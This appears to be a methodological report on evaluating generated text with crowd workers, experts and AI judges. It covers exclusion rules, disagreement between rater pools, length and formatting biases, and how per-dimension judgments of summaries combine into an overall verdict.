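Prolific expects comprehension checks to come at the start of a study and test the instructions while the information is still visible. The question about the filter pipes comes at the end and allows one attempt, so failing it is not a valid reason for rejection. The researcher should use the question to measure accuracy, pay all 400 workers and budget $240.

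Prolific also allows rejection when its software finds that a written answer is clearly not the worker's own. Prolific reports that the software detects about four in five AI-assisted answers and wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are AI-assisted, the software flags about 40 of those and about six genuine ones, so about one flag in eight is wrong. Prolific recommends that researchers review flagged answers and consider the worker's explanation before rejecting any.

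### Fixing the rules and reporting the losses

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by writing down the exclusion rules before collecting any data. It also helps to apply the rules while the answers are still labelled "left" and "right", so that nobody can see which model an exclusion would favour. The University of Pittsburgh advises researchers to state in the consent form what will lead to rejection. Limiting the number of tasks per worker keeps one careless person from supplying half the data.

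The paper should give the number of responses at every stage, with separate counts for each rule and for lost answers, workers and items. It should also give the main result with and without the exclusions. If the 100 failed responses in the invented study had split evenly on informativeness, the report could look like this:

| Stage | Responses | Votes for B on informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted and paid | 400 | 215 (53.8%) |
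| Excluded for a failed comprehension check | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Kept | 300 | 165 (55%) |

Guessing would produce an even split, so these figures support the exclusions. If the responses that failed the comprehension check had favoured A by 70 to 30, B would have received only 49% of all 400 votes, and excluding them would have changed which summariser came first. Before calling B better, the researcher would then need to find out why people who fail the check prefer A.

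## Comparisons between crowd workers, experts and AI judges

Choosing whether to recruit crowd workers or experts is a bigger decision than choosing which workers' votes to exclude, and it comes first. The two groups may notice different things in the same text.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling human writing from that of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories. Only the teachers could tell human stories from a model's, though the workers did better when they saw the two side by side.

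In both papers the researchers knew which texts people had written, so they could count mistakes. But preferences have no known correct answers, so a difference between crowd workers and experts doesn't show which group is right.

### Different labels, same ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with experts on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair and could call it a tie. The two experts gave different answers for 50.1% of pairs. Because two judges who disagree have no majority, Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other.

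| Labels from the two pools | Share of the 2,885 pairs | Number, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 76.4% | 2,204 |
| One pool chose a winner, the other a tie | 14.4% | 415 |
| Opposite winners | 9.2% | 265 |

Experts and crowd workers gave different labels to 23.6% of the pairs, but Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either set of labels.

Both results can be true because reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts judge 1,000 pairs from models A and B and choose B on 580, and the crowd picks the other model on 92 of the pairs. If 48 of those switch from B to A and 44 from A to B, B still wins 576. If all 92 switched from B to A, B would win only 488 and lose to A.

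In MultiPref the reversals mostly cancelled out. Changing from experts to crowd workers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the shifts left the order unchanged. A company that only wanted to know which model was best could therefore have hired either group. The individual labels still differ between the groups, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them or tests an AI judge against them.

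The 2,885 pairs are probably easier than the rest. If 90% of people would choose the same one of two options, two people agree 82% of the time, so two pools of two are both unanimous 67% of the time. If people are evenly divided, both pools are unanimous only 25% of the time. Keeping unanimous pairs therefore favours those with a clear winner, which is why Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound.

The figures lack a baseline for how often two pairs of people from the same pool would differ. If 70% of people would choose A on some item, 20% B and 10% a tie, two unanimous pairs drawn from that population would still give different labels 17% of the time. On MT-bench, the set of questions with expert judges, Jha also compared the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts. The two groups differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items. They named opposite winners on 8.5%, about the same rate as in the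 figures above, although no crowd workers were involved.

A researcher could test the role of expertise directly by regrouping the four votes on each MultiPref pair into two mixed pools, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and repeating the count. If the mixed pools chose opposite winners as often as the expert and crowd pools did, expertise would explain little of the original difference.

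### The effect of the tie rule

Using all 10,461 pairs requires a rule for pools that split. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means that a pool split between A and anything else counts as A, and a pool split between B and a tie counts as B.

| Rule for a split pool | Different labels | Opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
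| Count it as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie (used for Jha's ranking) | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The same votes give rates of opposite winners ranging from 2.5% to 29.8%. The first two rows count the same pairs, about 265, because only unanimous pools can name a winner if a split counts as a tie. Under that rule, the count is divided by 10,461 instead of 2,885.

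Only the last tie rule changed the ranking. The mirror-image rule did not, so Jha attributes the change to a quirk of the data, in which B won 1.78 times as often as A. That explanation is plausible, but a researcher who chose the last rule in good faith would have reported that the choice of pool reorders most of the models. With only two people per pool, the tie rule decides about half of the expert labels. A third annotator would have settled many of these ties.

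### What happens on a longer leaderboard

Six models are few, and one of the gaps between them was very large. Jha estimated what the same change of pool would do to longer rankings. Two neighbours swap places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them and goes the right way. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If q is the chance that one pair of neighbours swaps, then for K models

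chance that at least one pair swaps = 1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1)

The six models covered a range of about 20 points. Spreading more models over the same range makes the gaps smaller, which raises q, and also adds more pairs that could swap. The formula roughly reproduces Jha's results:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that one pair swaps (q) | Jha's chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
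| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the models are evenly spaced, that their shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, and that changing the pool matters as much elsewhere as it did in MultiPref. Jha points out that models are more tightly bunched on real leaderboards, which would make swaps more likely.

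Jha trusts the extrapolation mainly because a second method, resampling the real MultiPref items, also changed the rank of at least one model in 28% of trials. The match looks like a coincidence. The real models are not evenly spaced, and Jha estimates that the closest two, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. On that estimate, the chance that at least one pair swaps is at least 38%. The formula gives roughly 60% when applied to the five real gaps.

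Part of the measured shift is also sampling error. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and two pools with identical tastes but this much disagreement would still produce shifts of around one point. Jha's general point holds, because rankings change more easily on a crowded leaderboard than on a short one with wide gaps. But the evidence is far too imprecise to support a figure like 0.9997, and a swap between neighbouring models one point apart hardly matters.

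### Which people an AI judge agrees with

Researchers often defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more with crowd workers than with experts.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Crowd's lead | Crowd's lead in the main planned analysis |
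|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

The first three columns of figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped. The last column covers all pairs, and two of its three confidence intervals touch zero. So these judges probably do lean towards the crowd, but only slightly.

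Its cause is unknown. Jha suggests that these models may have learned from preference data that crowd workers supplied, but Jha had no way to check this. How often each pool calls a tie could also matter, because a judge that rarely calls ties will agree more with a pool that also rarely does.

The order of the answers and the response format mattered more than the pool. The judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. One judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs when Jha changed only the required response format.

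Agreement figures can also overstate an AI judge's advantage over people when the judge is compared with a human majority, which is easier to match than one person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the human majority on which argument was more persuasive 72.0% of the time, while two people matched each other 56.0% of the time. If each person is right 67% of the time, as the 56.0% suggests, and errors are independent, a person would match the majority of five others about 60% of the time. The AI judge's lead would then be 12 points instead of 16.

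In *LLMAdBench*, five of the eight AI judges, from five different companies, agreed more with one another than with the other three, so their votes may not be independent.

The largest gap between people and AI judges is in fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and one from an ordinary model. The students gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. A set of AI judges, which rated each story separately, scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs.

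Some of that gap is expected, because a judge with no randomness can turn a slight general preference into the same choice in nearly every pair, much as a very large panel does under majority vote. This could explain the pairs in which GPT-5 faced the older GPT-4o, where the students leaned the same way as the AI judges. It can't explain the DeepSeek pairs, where the AI judges chose the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs but the students gave it only 42.9% of their votes. The students' result there was compatible with an even split, but not with a rate of 19 out of 20.

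### Crowd workers, experts and models on one task

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* covers all three groups, but they labeled single texts instead of comparing pairs. The three researchers, PhD students trained in political science, took yes-or-no questions, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, from 14 published studies. They answered the questions themselves, without discussing difficult cases, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers.

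Crowd workers judged 20 texts per study. On those texts, agreement with the three researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The models agreed with the researchers more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. Five specialists then labelled the same texts for two of the studies. The table gives the share of identical answers.

| Who is compared | Texts on which the models agreed most | Texts on which they agreed least |
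|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| A specialist and a researcher | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A specialist and a model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Two crowd workers | 60.4% | 65.6% |

On the easier texts, specialists, researchers and models nearly all gave the same answer, while two crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time on a question with two options. On the harder texts, the crowd workers did slightly better than everyone else, but there were too few texts to draw a conclusion from the difference. A pairwise study might well have different results, because workers would not first have to learn a political scientist's definition.

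When a model and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examined pairs of texts that an AI model's scores and scores based on human comparisons ranked in opposite orders. Four new people judged these pairs without knowing which order came from which source, and they agreed with the AI's order more often. This kind of blind tiebreak is cheap and more informative than assuming that the first human labels are correct.

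Experts can also notice things that lay readers miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the poster's view of events, which may feel supportive but can make a quarrel worse. By majority vote, lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had marked, and correctly found none in 86% of the replies without one. Two AI judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters.

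Errors at these rates shrink a real difference between two models:

difference that lay raters see = true difference × (0.60 + 0.86 − 1)

If one model endorses the writer in 40% of its replies and another in 20%, the lay majority will find endorsement in 32% and 23%. The models stay in the right order, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 9. Asking about overall quality might not reveal which model endorses the writer more often, because Chi and colleagues found that lay raters considered friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

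### Mistakes, tastes and several good answers

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators as error, which more votes will average out. Others think that people often want different things, or that both texts are acceptable, so a majority label hides real information. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this second view to experts and treats their disagreement as part of its subject.

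Error better explains the crowd workers' answers on the easier political texts, because those questions had written definitions and every other group found them clear. The same experiment also shows that researchers can lower agreement by writing unclear instructions. For one study with low agreement, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 among the three researchers and from 0.05 to 0.36 among crowd workers, though the crowd worker figures compare one group of 10 with another of 12.

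Carelessness is a poor explanation for disagreement between annotators who have plenty of time and good pay. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, nearly all of them computer scientists, at about $31 an hour. The experts ranked sets of long research reports by three AI systems and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set. They agreed with each other 55.0% of the time.

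Perhaps several of the texts were good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. One of their examples asks when the country became independent. Either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be a reasonable answer. They showed each of 107 prompts, with three AI answers, to three people and asked whether each answer was acceptable, instead of making them choose one. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each won the approval of two or more people, so a majority vote for a single winner would have discarded the others.

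This is good evidence that people often accept more than one answer, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the discarded answers reflect different cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each participant had approved answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts, which is almost exactly what happened. "Acceptable" is also a low standard, since someone who accepts two summaries may still strongly prefer one.

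Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner for each prompt is misleading, because the answer labelled A won 57 prompts and B only 36, although B had more approvals in total (220 against 212). But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place. If the software broke ties in favour of the earlier letter, that alone would make A win far too often, and the reported counts are consistent with this explanation.

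The UPHELD conversations offer more direct evidence about forced choices. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five annotators rate AI-written replies in conversations by professional scriptwriters. In a pilot, they asked which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the team instead asked whether a single reply was reasonable. They give no figures for the pilot.

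In the main data, annotators agreed moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33. One AI judge matched their most common answer 75.5% of the time when only two of the five annotators had given it, and 93% of the time when all five had. This pattern doesn't settle whether annotators disagree because some make mistakes or because some items have several good answers. Unanimous labels would be easier to match under either explanation, because they are more likely to be correct or because those items have only one good answer.

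The seven students who compared stories provide the best evidence for lasting differences in taste. Two students judging the same pair agreed on overall preference 51.9% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. But one student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If all seven had the same 55% chance of choosing that model's story, nearly all of them would be expected to choose it in about 42% to 68% of pairs.

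*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gives two further, weaker arguments that the disagreement was not random. The first is that all seven students agreed on three pairs, but seven people flipping coins would agree on about one pair in 60. The second is that most students' overall choices matched their own answers on at least one narrower question, such as which story was more engaging, but someone who picked a story on a whim and then favored it on every question would look just as consistent.

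They conclude that when agreement is near chance, the majority vote is "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample". Arithmetic supports this conclusion. If every pair of stories were equally contested, agreement of 51.9% would mean that about 60% of readers chose the more popular story in each pair. Two separate panels of seven readers would then reach the same majority on only 58% of pairs. The label on any one pair is therefore nearly uninformative, though the total over many pairs can still favour one model.

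### Judging the same pair twice

Votes from different people can't show whether a split comes from hesitation or from firm but opposite tastes. Suppose 60% of the votes on a pair of summaries go to A. Two very different groups of readers could produce that result:

| | Everyone leans slightly towards A | Two groups with firm tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given reader chooses A | 60% for everyone | 100% for six in ten readers, 0% for the rest |
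| Share of votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Two readers agree | 52% | 52% |
| One reader gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Only the last row differs, and a researcher can fill it in only by asking the same person again. With more votes, the researcher will establish that A is slightly better for everyone in the first group and that A is more popular in the second, where four in ten readers still prefer B.

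The general relationship is

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance

where the variance measures how much readers differ in their chance of choosing A. In the invented study of news summaries, two workers agreed on informativeness 69% of the time. If workers also repeated their own answers only 69% of the time, there would be no sign of lasting differences between them. If they repeated 90%, the extra 21 points would come from such differences.

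Few studies report how often people make the same choice when shown a pair again. The 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* means little without knowing how often different people agreed on the same pairs. The story researchers checked reading times and how leaving out each student changed the results, but they do not report showing anyone a pair twice.

The second showing should come late enough for people to have forgotten their first answer, and the two texts should change sides. Otherwise a worker who always clicks left would look perfectly consistent. Even then, a repeated judgement separates only some of the explanations:

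| Why someone disagrees with the others | Second answer | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing without reading | Often changes | A comprehension check |
| Both texts seem equally good | Often changes | An option to accept both |
| A different taste | Usually stays the same | Asking for the reason |
| A misunderstood question | Usually stays the same | Clearer instructions, then a third judgement |
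| A habit of choosing the longer text | Usually stays the same | Gold questions in which the shorter text is better |

A worker's consistency therefore doesn't prove whether they judged carefully. But having 50 workers each judge four articles a second time would cost only $120 at the invented study's rate of $0.60 per response. This would measure how often workers agree with themselves to within about six percentage points, or slightly less precisely if some workers are much more consistent than others.

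## Experiments on informativeness, conciseness and overall preference

Two equally careful workers can choose different winners from the same summaries if they understand the question differently. This is a particular risk with informativeness and conciseness, because adding a fact usually makes a summary both more informative and longer.

### Eight facts or six

For another article in the invented study, summary A gives eight relevant facts in 120 words, while summary B gives six in 60 words but repeats one.

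| What the researcher counts | Summary A | Summary B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts covered | 8 | 6 | A |
| Words per fact | 15 | 10 | B |
| Facts stated twice | 0 | 1 | A |

The first row is a reasonable measure of informativeness, and the other two are reasonable measures of conciseness. By these measures, A is the more informative summary. It is also more concise if conciseness means not repeating oneself, but the other summary is more concise if it means using few words per fact.

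Published definitions differ in the same way. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) defines density as how much substantive content a text has for its length, and lists repetition separately as a matter of style. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), which describes an automatic scoring method, defines a concise answer as one that is "to the point", without unnecessary detail. By that definition, A's two extra facts could count against A.

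Other definitions mix informativeness or conciseness with other qualities. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), a summary earns the top score for informativeness only if it gives all the essential information "in a single, concise sentence". The annotation guidelines in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combine informativeness with correctness and helpfulness, and conciseness with fluency. A low score on either combined scale doesn't show which quality was missing.

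Counting facts also takes judgement. In the swimming pool example, B's summary has 39 words and A's has 14. By one count, B contains seven facts and A contains three, so A is denser, at 4.7 words per fact against 5.6. But if the council's vote and its 7–4 result are counted separately, as are the petition and its number of signatures, B contains nine facts and is denser, at 4.3 words per fact. The worker who said that A wasted fewer words may simply have picked the shorter text.

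### What workers need to read

Judging informativeness properly requires reading the article. A worker who reads only the summaries can see that one contains more facts, but not whether those facts are important or true, and will probably judge by length instead.

Whether a sentence wastes words depends on the article too, although conciseness can seem easier to judge because length and repetition are visible in the summaries themselves. For example, "The pool will reopen if the county pays half" is padding if the county has already refused, but essential if it votes on the money next week.

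A failed comprehension check is stronger evidence against a worker's answer on informativeness than against their answer on conciseness, at least when conciseness means a lack of repetition. It would also help to ask a clearer question about conciseness, such as "Which summary could lose more words without losing important content?", so that workers know what to look for and that they need the article to answer.

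### Human summaries against five models

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of these qualities in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human-written summaries with those of five models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded conference talks and European Union laws in 24 languages.

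Three Prolific workers judged each of 1,820 samples. Each sample had a source and six summaries, one written by a person and five by the models, shown in random order and without names. The workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness (whether its claims are accurate), coherence and conciseness. They then ranked the six by overall quality.

To qualify, candidates had to score 20 samples that a specialist with a doctorate in the relevant field had already scored. Their scores had to correlate with the specialist's at 0.65 or more on each of the four dimensions, and 167 of 787 candidates passed. For each type of source, the reference scores came from a single specialist.

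In a smaller test on 120 samples, the team calculated how often the human summary beat the models' summaries on each dimension, averaged over the five models.

| Dimension | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% |
| Faithfulness | 68% |
| Conciseness | 49% |
| Coherence | 42% |

With 120 samples, the standard error of each figure is at most 4.6 points. The result is clear for informativeness and a tie for conciseness. The models' lead on coherence would be uncertain from these samples alone, but over all 1,820 samples the difference in coherence scores was significant for four of the five models. The difference in conciseness scores was significant for only one model.

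The tie on conciseness is surprising. The human summaries were shorter than the models' and workers found them more informative, so by the facts-per-word definition they should have won easily. Under the guidelines, however, workers had to look for repetition and verbosity, and a long summary can be free of both. The top score also required a summary to convey "all essential information", so the conciseness score partly depended on informativeness.

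Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had an unfair disadvantage or advantage. Replacing the detailed instructions with a one-sentence prompt raised the human win rate on informativeness to 75%, and asking the models to list the main claims before writing lowered it to 66%. The models might also have seen the published human summaries in training, so the team paid 81 people to write 120 new ones, with up to two hours for each. With these new summaries, the human lead on informativeness grew for all five types of source. Gienapp and colleagues got the opposite result for search answers, perhaps partly because their freelancers had about ten minutes.

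The team derived these win rates from scores and rankings of six summaries, not from direct comparisons of two. Six summaries scored on a five-point scale always include at least one tied pair. If 40% of pairs were tied and each tie counted as half a win, a win rate of 71% would mean that the human summary won 85% of the untied pairs. A forced choice between two summaries might therefore have given a larger lead on informativeness, and perhaps a winner on conciseness.

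Agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.70 and 0.84 for every dimension and type of source. But the team calculated alpha after excluding workers whose correlation with the others fell below 0.60, so the high values are not independent evidence that the scores are reliable.

The highest alpha, 0.84, was for the informativeness of summaries of Chinese novels. According to the prompt given to the models, the novels could be more than 100,000 characters long. At 300 characters a minute, a novel of that length would take over five hours to read. The quality control included no comprehension check, and it is very unlikely that three workers read each of the 300 novels in full. They may have agreed because they all relied on the same clue in the summaries, such as the number of named characters. The result may still be right, but the evidence is better for the news articles, which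 a worker could realistically read.

### Long answers with planted errors

Researchers noticed several years ago that an overall preference can hide serious faults. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, with different kinds of deliberate mistakes and at two lengths, and corrected the answers by hand where necessary. Then 377 Mechanical Turk workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. A group of 20 people with master's degrees judged 200 of the same comparisons.

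The table shows some of the ratings, on the chess-style scale that leaderboards use.

| Answer | Crowd, about 100 words | Crowd, about 50 words | Experts, about 100 words | Experts, about 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

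Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors to a long one lowered its rating by only 66. They rated a long answer with major errors 55 points above a short correct one, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons between the two. The experts correctly preferred the short answer, rating it 137 points higher.

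The major errors were easy to spot. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Workers who missed this probably hadn't read the answer properly, and the study's only safeguards were requiring a good record and a 20-second wait before submission. The result therefore applies to weakly screened workers, and better-screened ones might do better.

Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which greatly improved GPT-4's judgments but not the crowd workers'. When judging overall quality, GPT-4 had preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, but it rated the correct ones much higher on accuracy. Workers gave short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955, which is nearly the same. A separate question on accuracy is useful only if workers check the facts.

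### What goes into an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of Prolific workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and a different group score the same texts for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, far more than factual errors or claims that contradicted the source.

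A second experiment suggests people often fail to notice errors, so their preferences may not mean that they care little about accuracy. The researchers told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the workers'.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
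|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers ranked the three tones in the reverse order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what the experiment was about, and they checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so their ordering could be partly due to chance. However, the gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance, and it grows with the confidence of the tone.

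Separate questions did not fully solve the problem here either. As a test, the team showed workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less factual, and the team had told workers to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Workers still marked them as less factual. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of a text influences judgments of its particular qualities.

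Checking for errors also influenced the overall scores. Workers who checked first gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than those of workers who had never seen the error list. In the 2026 summary study, human summaries beat each model 66–90% of the time in the overall rankings, a stronger result than on most of the separate dimensions, even though Liu and colleagues argue that overall preferences favour models because readers are drawn to fluent writing. The order of the questions may explain this. Their workers had just scored every summary for informativeness and faithfulness, where the human summaries did best, and might have ranked the models higher if they had seen only the overall question.

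### Length and formatting in recent votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. The votes came from a French government site that collects them much as Arena does. They added the differences in length, formatting and language between the two answers to a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each feature relates to winning, while accounting for which models wrote the answers.

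The table gives the change when two answers differ by one standard deviation in a feature, which is a fairly typical gap. The last column applies this change to two answers that would otherwise be equally likely to win.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Resulting win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

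These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up for a model that writes in the same style every time. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

Length mattered most when answers were short. The same kind of difference in length raised the odds by 44.6% among the shorter half of answers, but by only 6.3% among the longer half. Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, with scores rising as answers got longer until they became repetitive. This pattern fits the idea that people want enough information and stop rewarding length once they have it, whereas the effect of a simple bias towards long text would not level off.

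Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell whether style influenced the voters or whether better models also format their answers well. If style were pure bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't use votes. But for 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, the score's correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking and 0.64 with the fully adjusted one. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the view that the adjusted ranking is the true one. They recommend publishing both rankings.

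Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly, by changing it. They had lawyers compare legal documents of deliberately different quality, and found that the better documents were usually also longer. For 300 comparisons, they replaced the worse document with a new version that was longer than the better one, and had lawyers judge the pair again.

In an invented example, lawyers choose the better document 70% of the time when it is longer and 44% of the time when it is shorter. The average, 57%, is 7 points above chance, which reflects quality. Length adds or subtracts 13 points. When the better document is longer, length therefore accounts for 13 of its 20 points above chance, or 65%.

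The real estimate was about 66%. It assumes that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new versions differ from the old ones only in length. The second assumption is doubtful, since a longer legal document may also cover more of the issues. Even so, the estimate is strong evidence that experienced professionals with time to read also respond to length or to something that comes with it.

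### Three ways to control for length

The simplest way to control for length is to compare summaries of similar length, either by giving both models the same word limit or by keeping only pairs whose lengths are close. When lengths are equal, the summary with more facts also has more facts per word, so informativeness and density cannot conflict. However, if a model normally writes 120 words, testing it with a 60-word limit shows little about what its users will receive. Keeping only pairs of similar length discards most of the data when one model nearly always writes more.

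The second control is to include length in the analysis:

log odds that a worker chooses B = b₀ + b₁ × (words in B − words in A)

Here b₁ is the change in the log odds of B winning for each extra word, and b₀ is the log odds at equal length. In a made-up case, B wins 58% of comparisons, its summaries are 40 words longer, and b₁ is 0.01. A win rate of 58% corresponds to log odds of 0.32. Subtracting the length effect of 40 × 0.01 = 0.40 leaves −0.08, or a win rate of 48% at equal length.

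This works only if the difference in length varies from one article to the next. If B were always 40 words longer, no analysis could separate the effect of its length from the effect of its other qualities. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used the same equation to test reward models, which predict human preferences. On one test, every model scored longer text higher, but each model's accuracy at equal length stayed within three percentage points of its original accuracy. A preference for length doesn't always change the result much, so it is worth checking whether it does before correcting for it.

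Both methods can overcorrect for length. A summary with eight facts usually needs more words than one with six, so adjusting an informativeness score for length penalises a summary for the content the question was meant to measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026), also about reward models, notes that earlier corrections often went too far and proposes the more sensible goal that length should make no difference between equally correct answers. For summaries, this would mean comparing a text with a padded version containing the same facts. Workers who choose the padded version as more informative are responding to length alone.

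The third control is to give each question to different workers, as Hosking and colleagues did. A worker who judges only conciseness can't carry over an opinion from the informativeness question, though a first impression of the text can still influence the answer. Twice as many people must then read each article. With three workers per question, the invented study would need 600 responses instead of 300 and cost up to $360 instead of $180. A cheaper option is to split the questions on a quarter of the articles and see whether the answers differ from those of workers who answered both.

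### When the dimensions and the overall vote disagree

Even when the answers on every dimension are good, combining them is still a problem. Three workers compare summaries A and B on three dimensions, and each picks the summary they chose on at least two dimensions as the overall winner.

| | Informativeness | Conciseness | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A | A | B | A |
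| Worker 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Worker 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | A | B | B | A |

A wins the overall vote two to one, but B wins two of the three dimensions and five of the nine individual votes. The results differ even though no worker has been careless or inconsistent. Two workers each prefer A on two dimensions and B on one, so they choose A overall. The third prefers B on all three, although two would have been enough for that worker to choose B overall.

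Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, and it is not especially rare. Nine votes between two options have 512 possible combinations. In 72 of them, the majority of the workers' overall choices and the majority of the dimensions give different winners. If every vote were a coin flip, this would happen on 14% of items. It would happen less often when one summary is clearly better, or when workers tend to choose the same summary on every dimension.

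A researcher who combines dimensions into one ranking therefore has to choose a rule, and the rule can decide the winner. In the 120-sample test of human summaries, the human win rates were 71% on informativeness, 49% on conciseness and 42% on coherence. Averaging these rates gives 54%, which puts the human summaries ahead. Counting the dimensions won instead puts the models ahead two to one, although their win on conciseness was practically a tie.

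The choice of dimensions also affects the average, even when the summaries stay the same, because each dimension gets equal weight. If the team had replaced coherence with separate questions about grammar and organisation, and the human summaries had won 42% on both, the average would have fallen from 54% to 51%. Adding faithfulness to the original three dimensions raises the 54% average to 57.5%.

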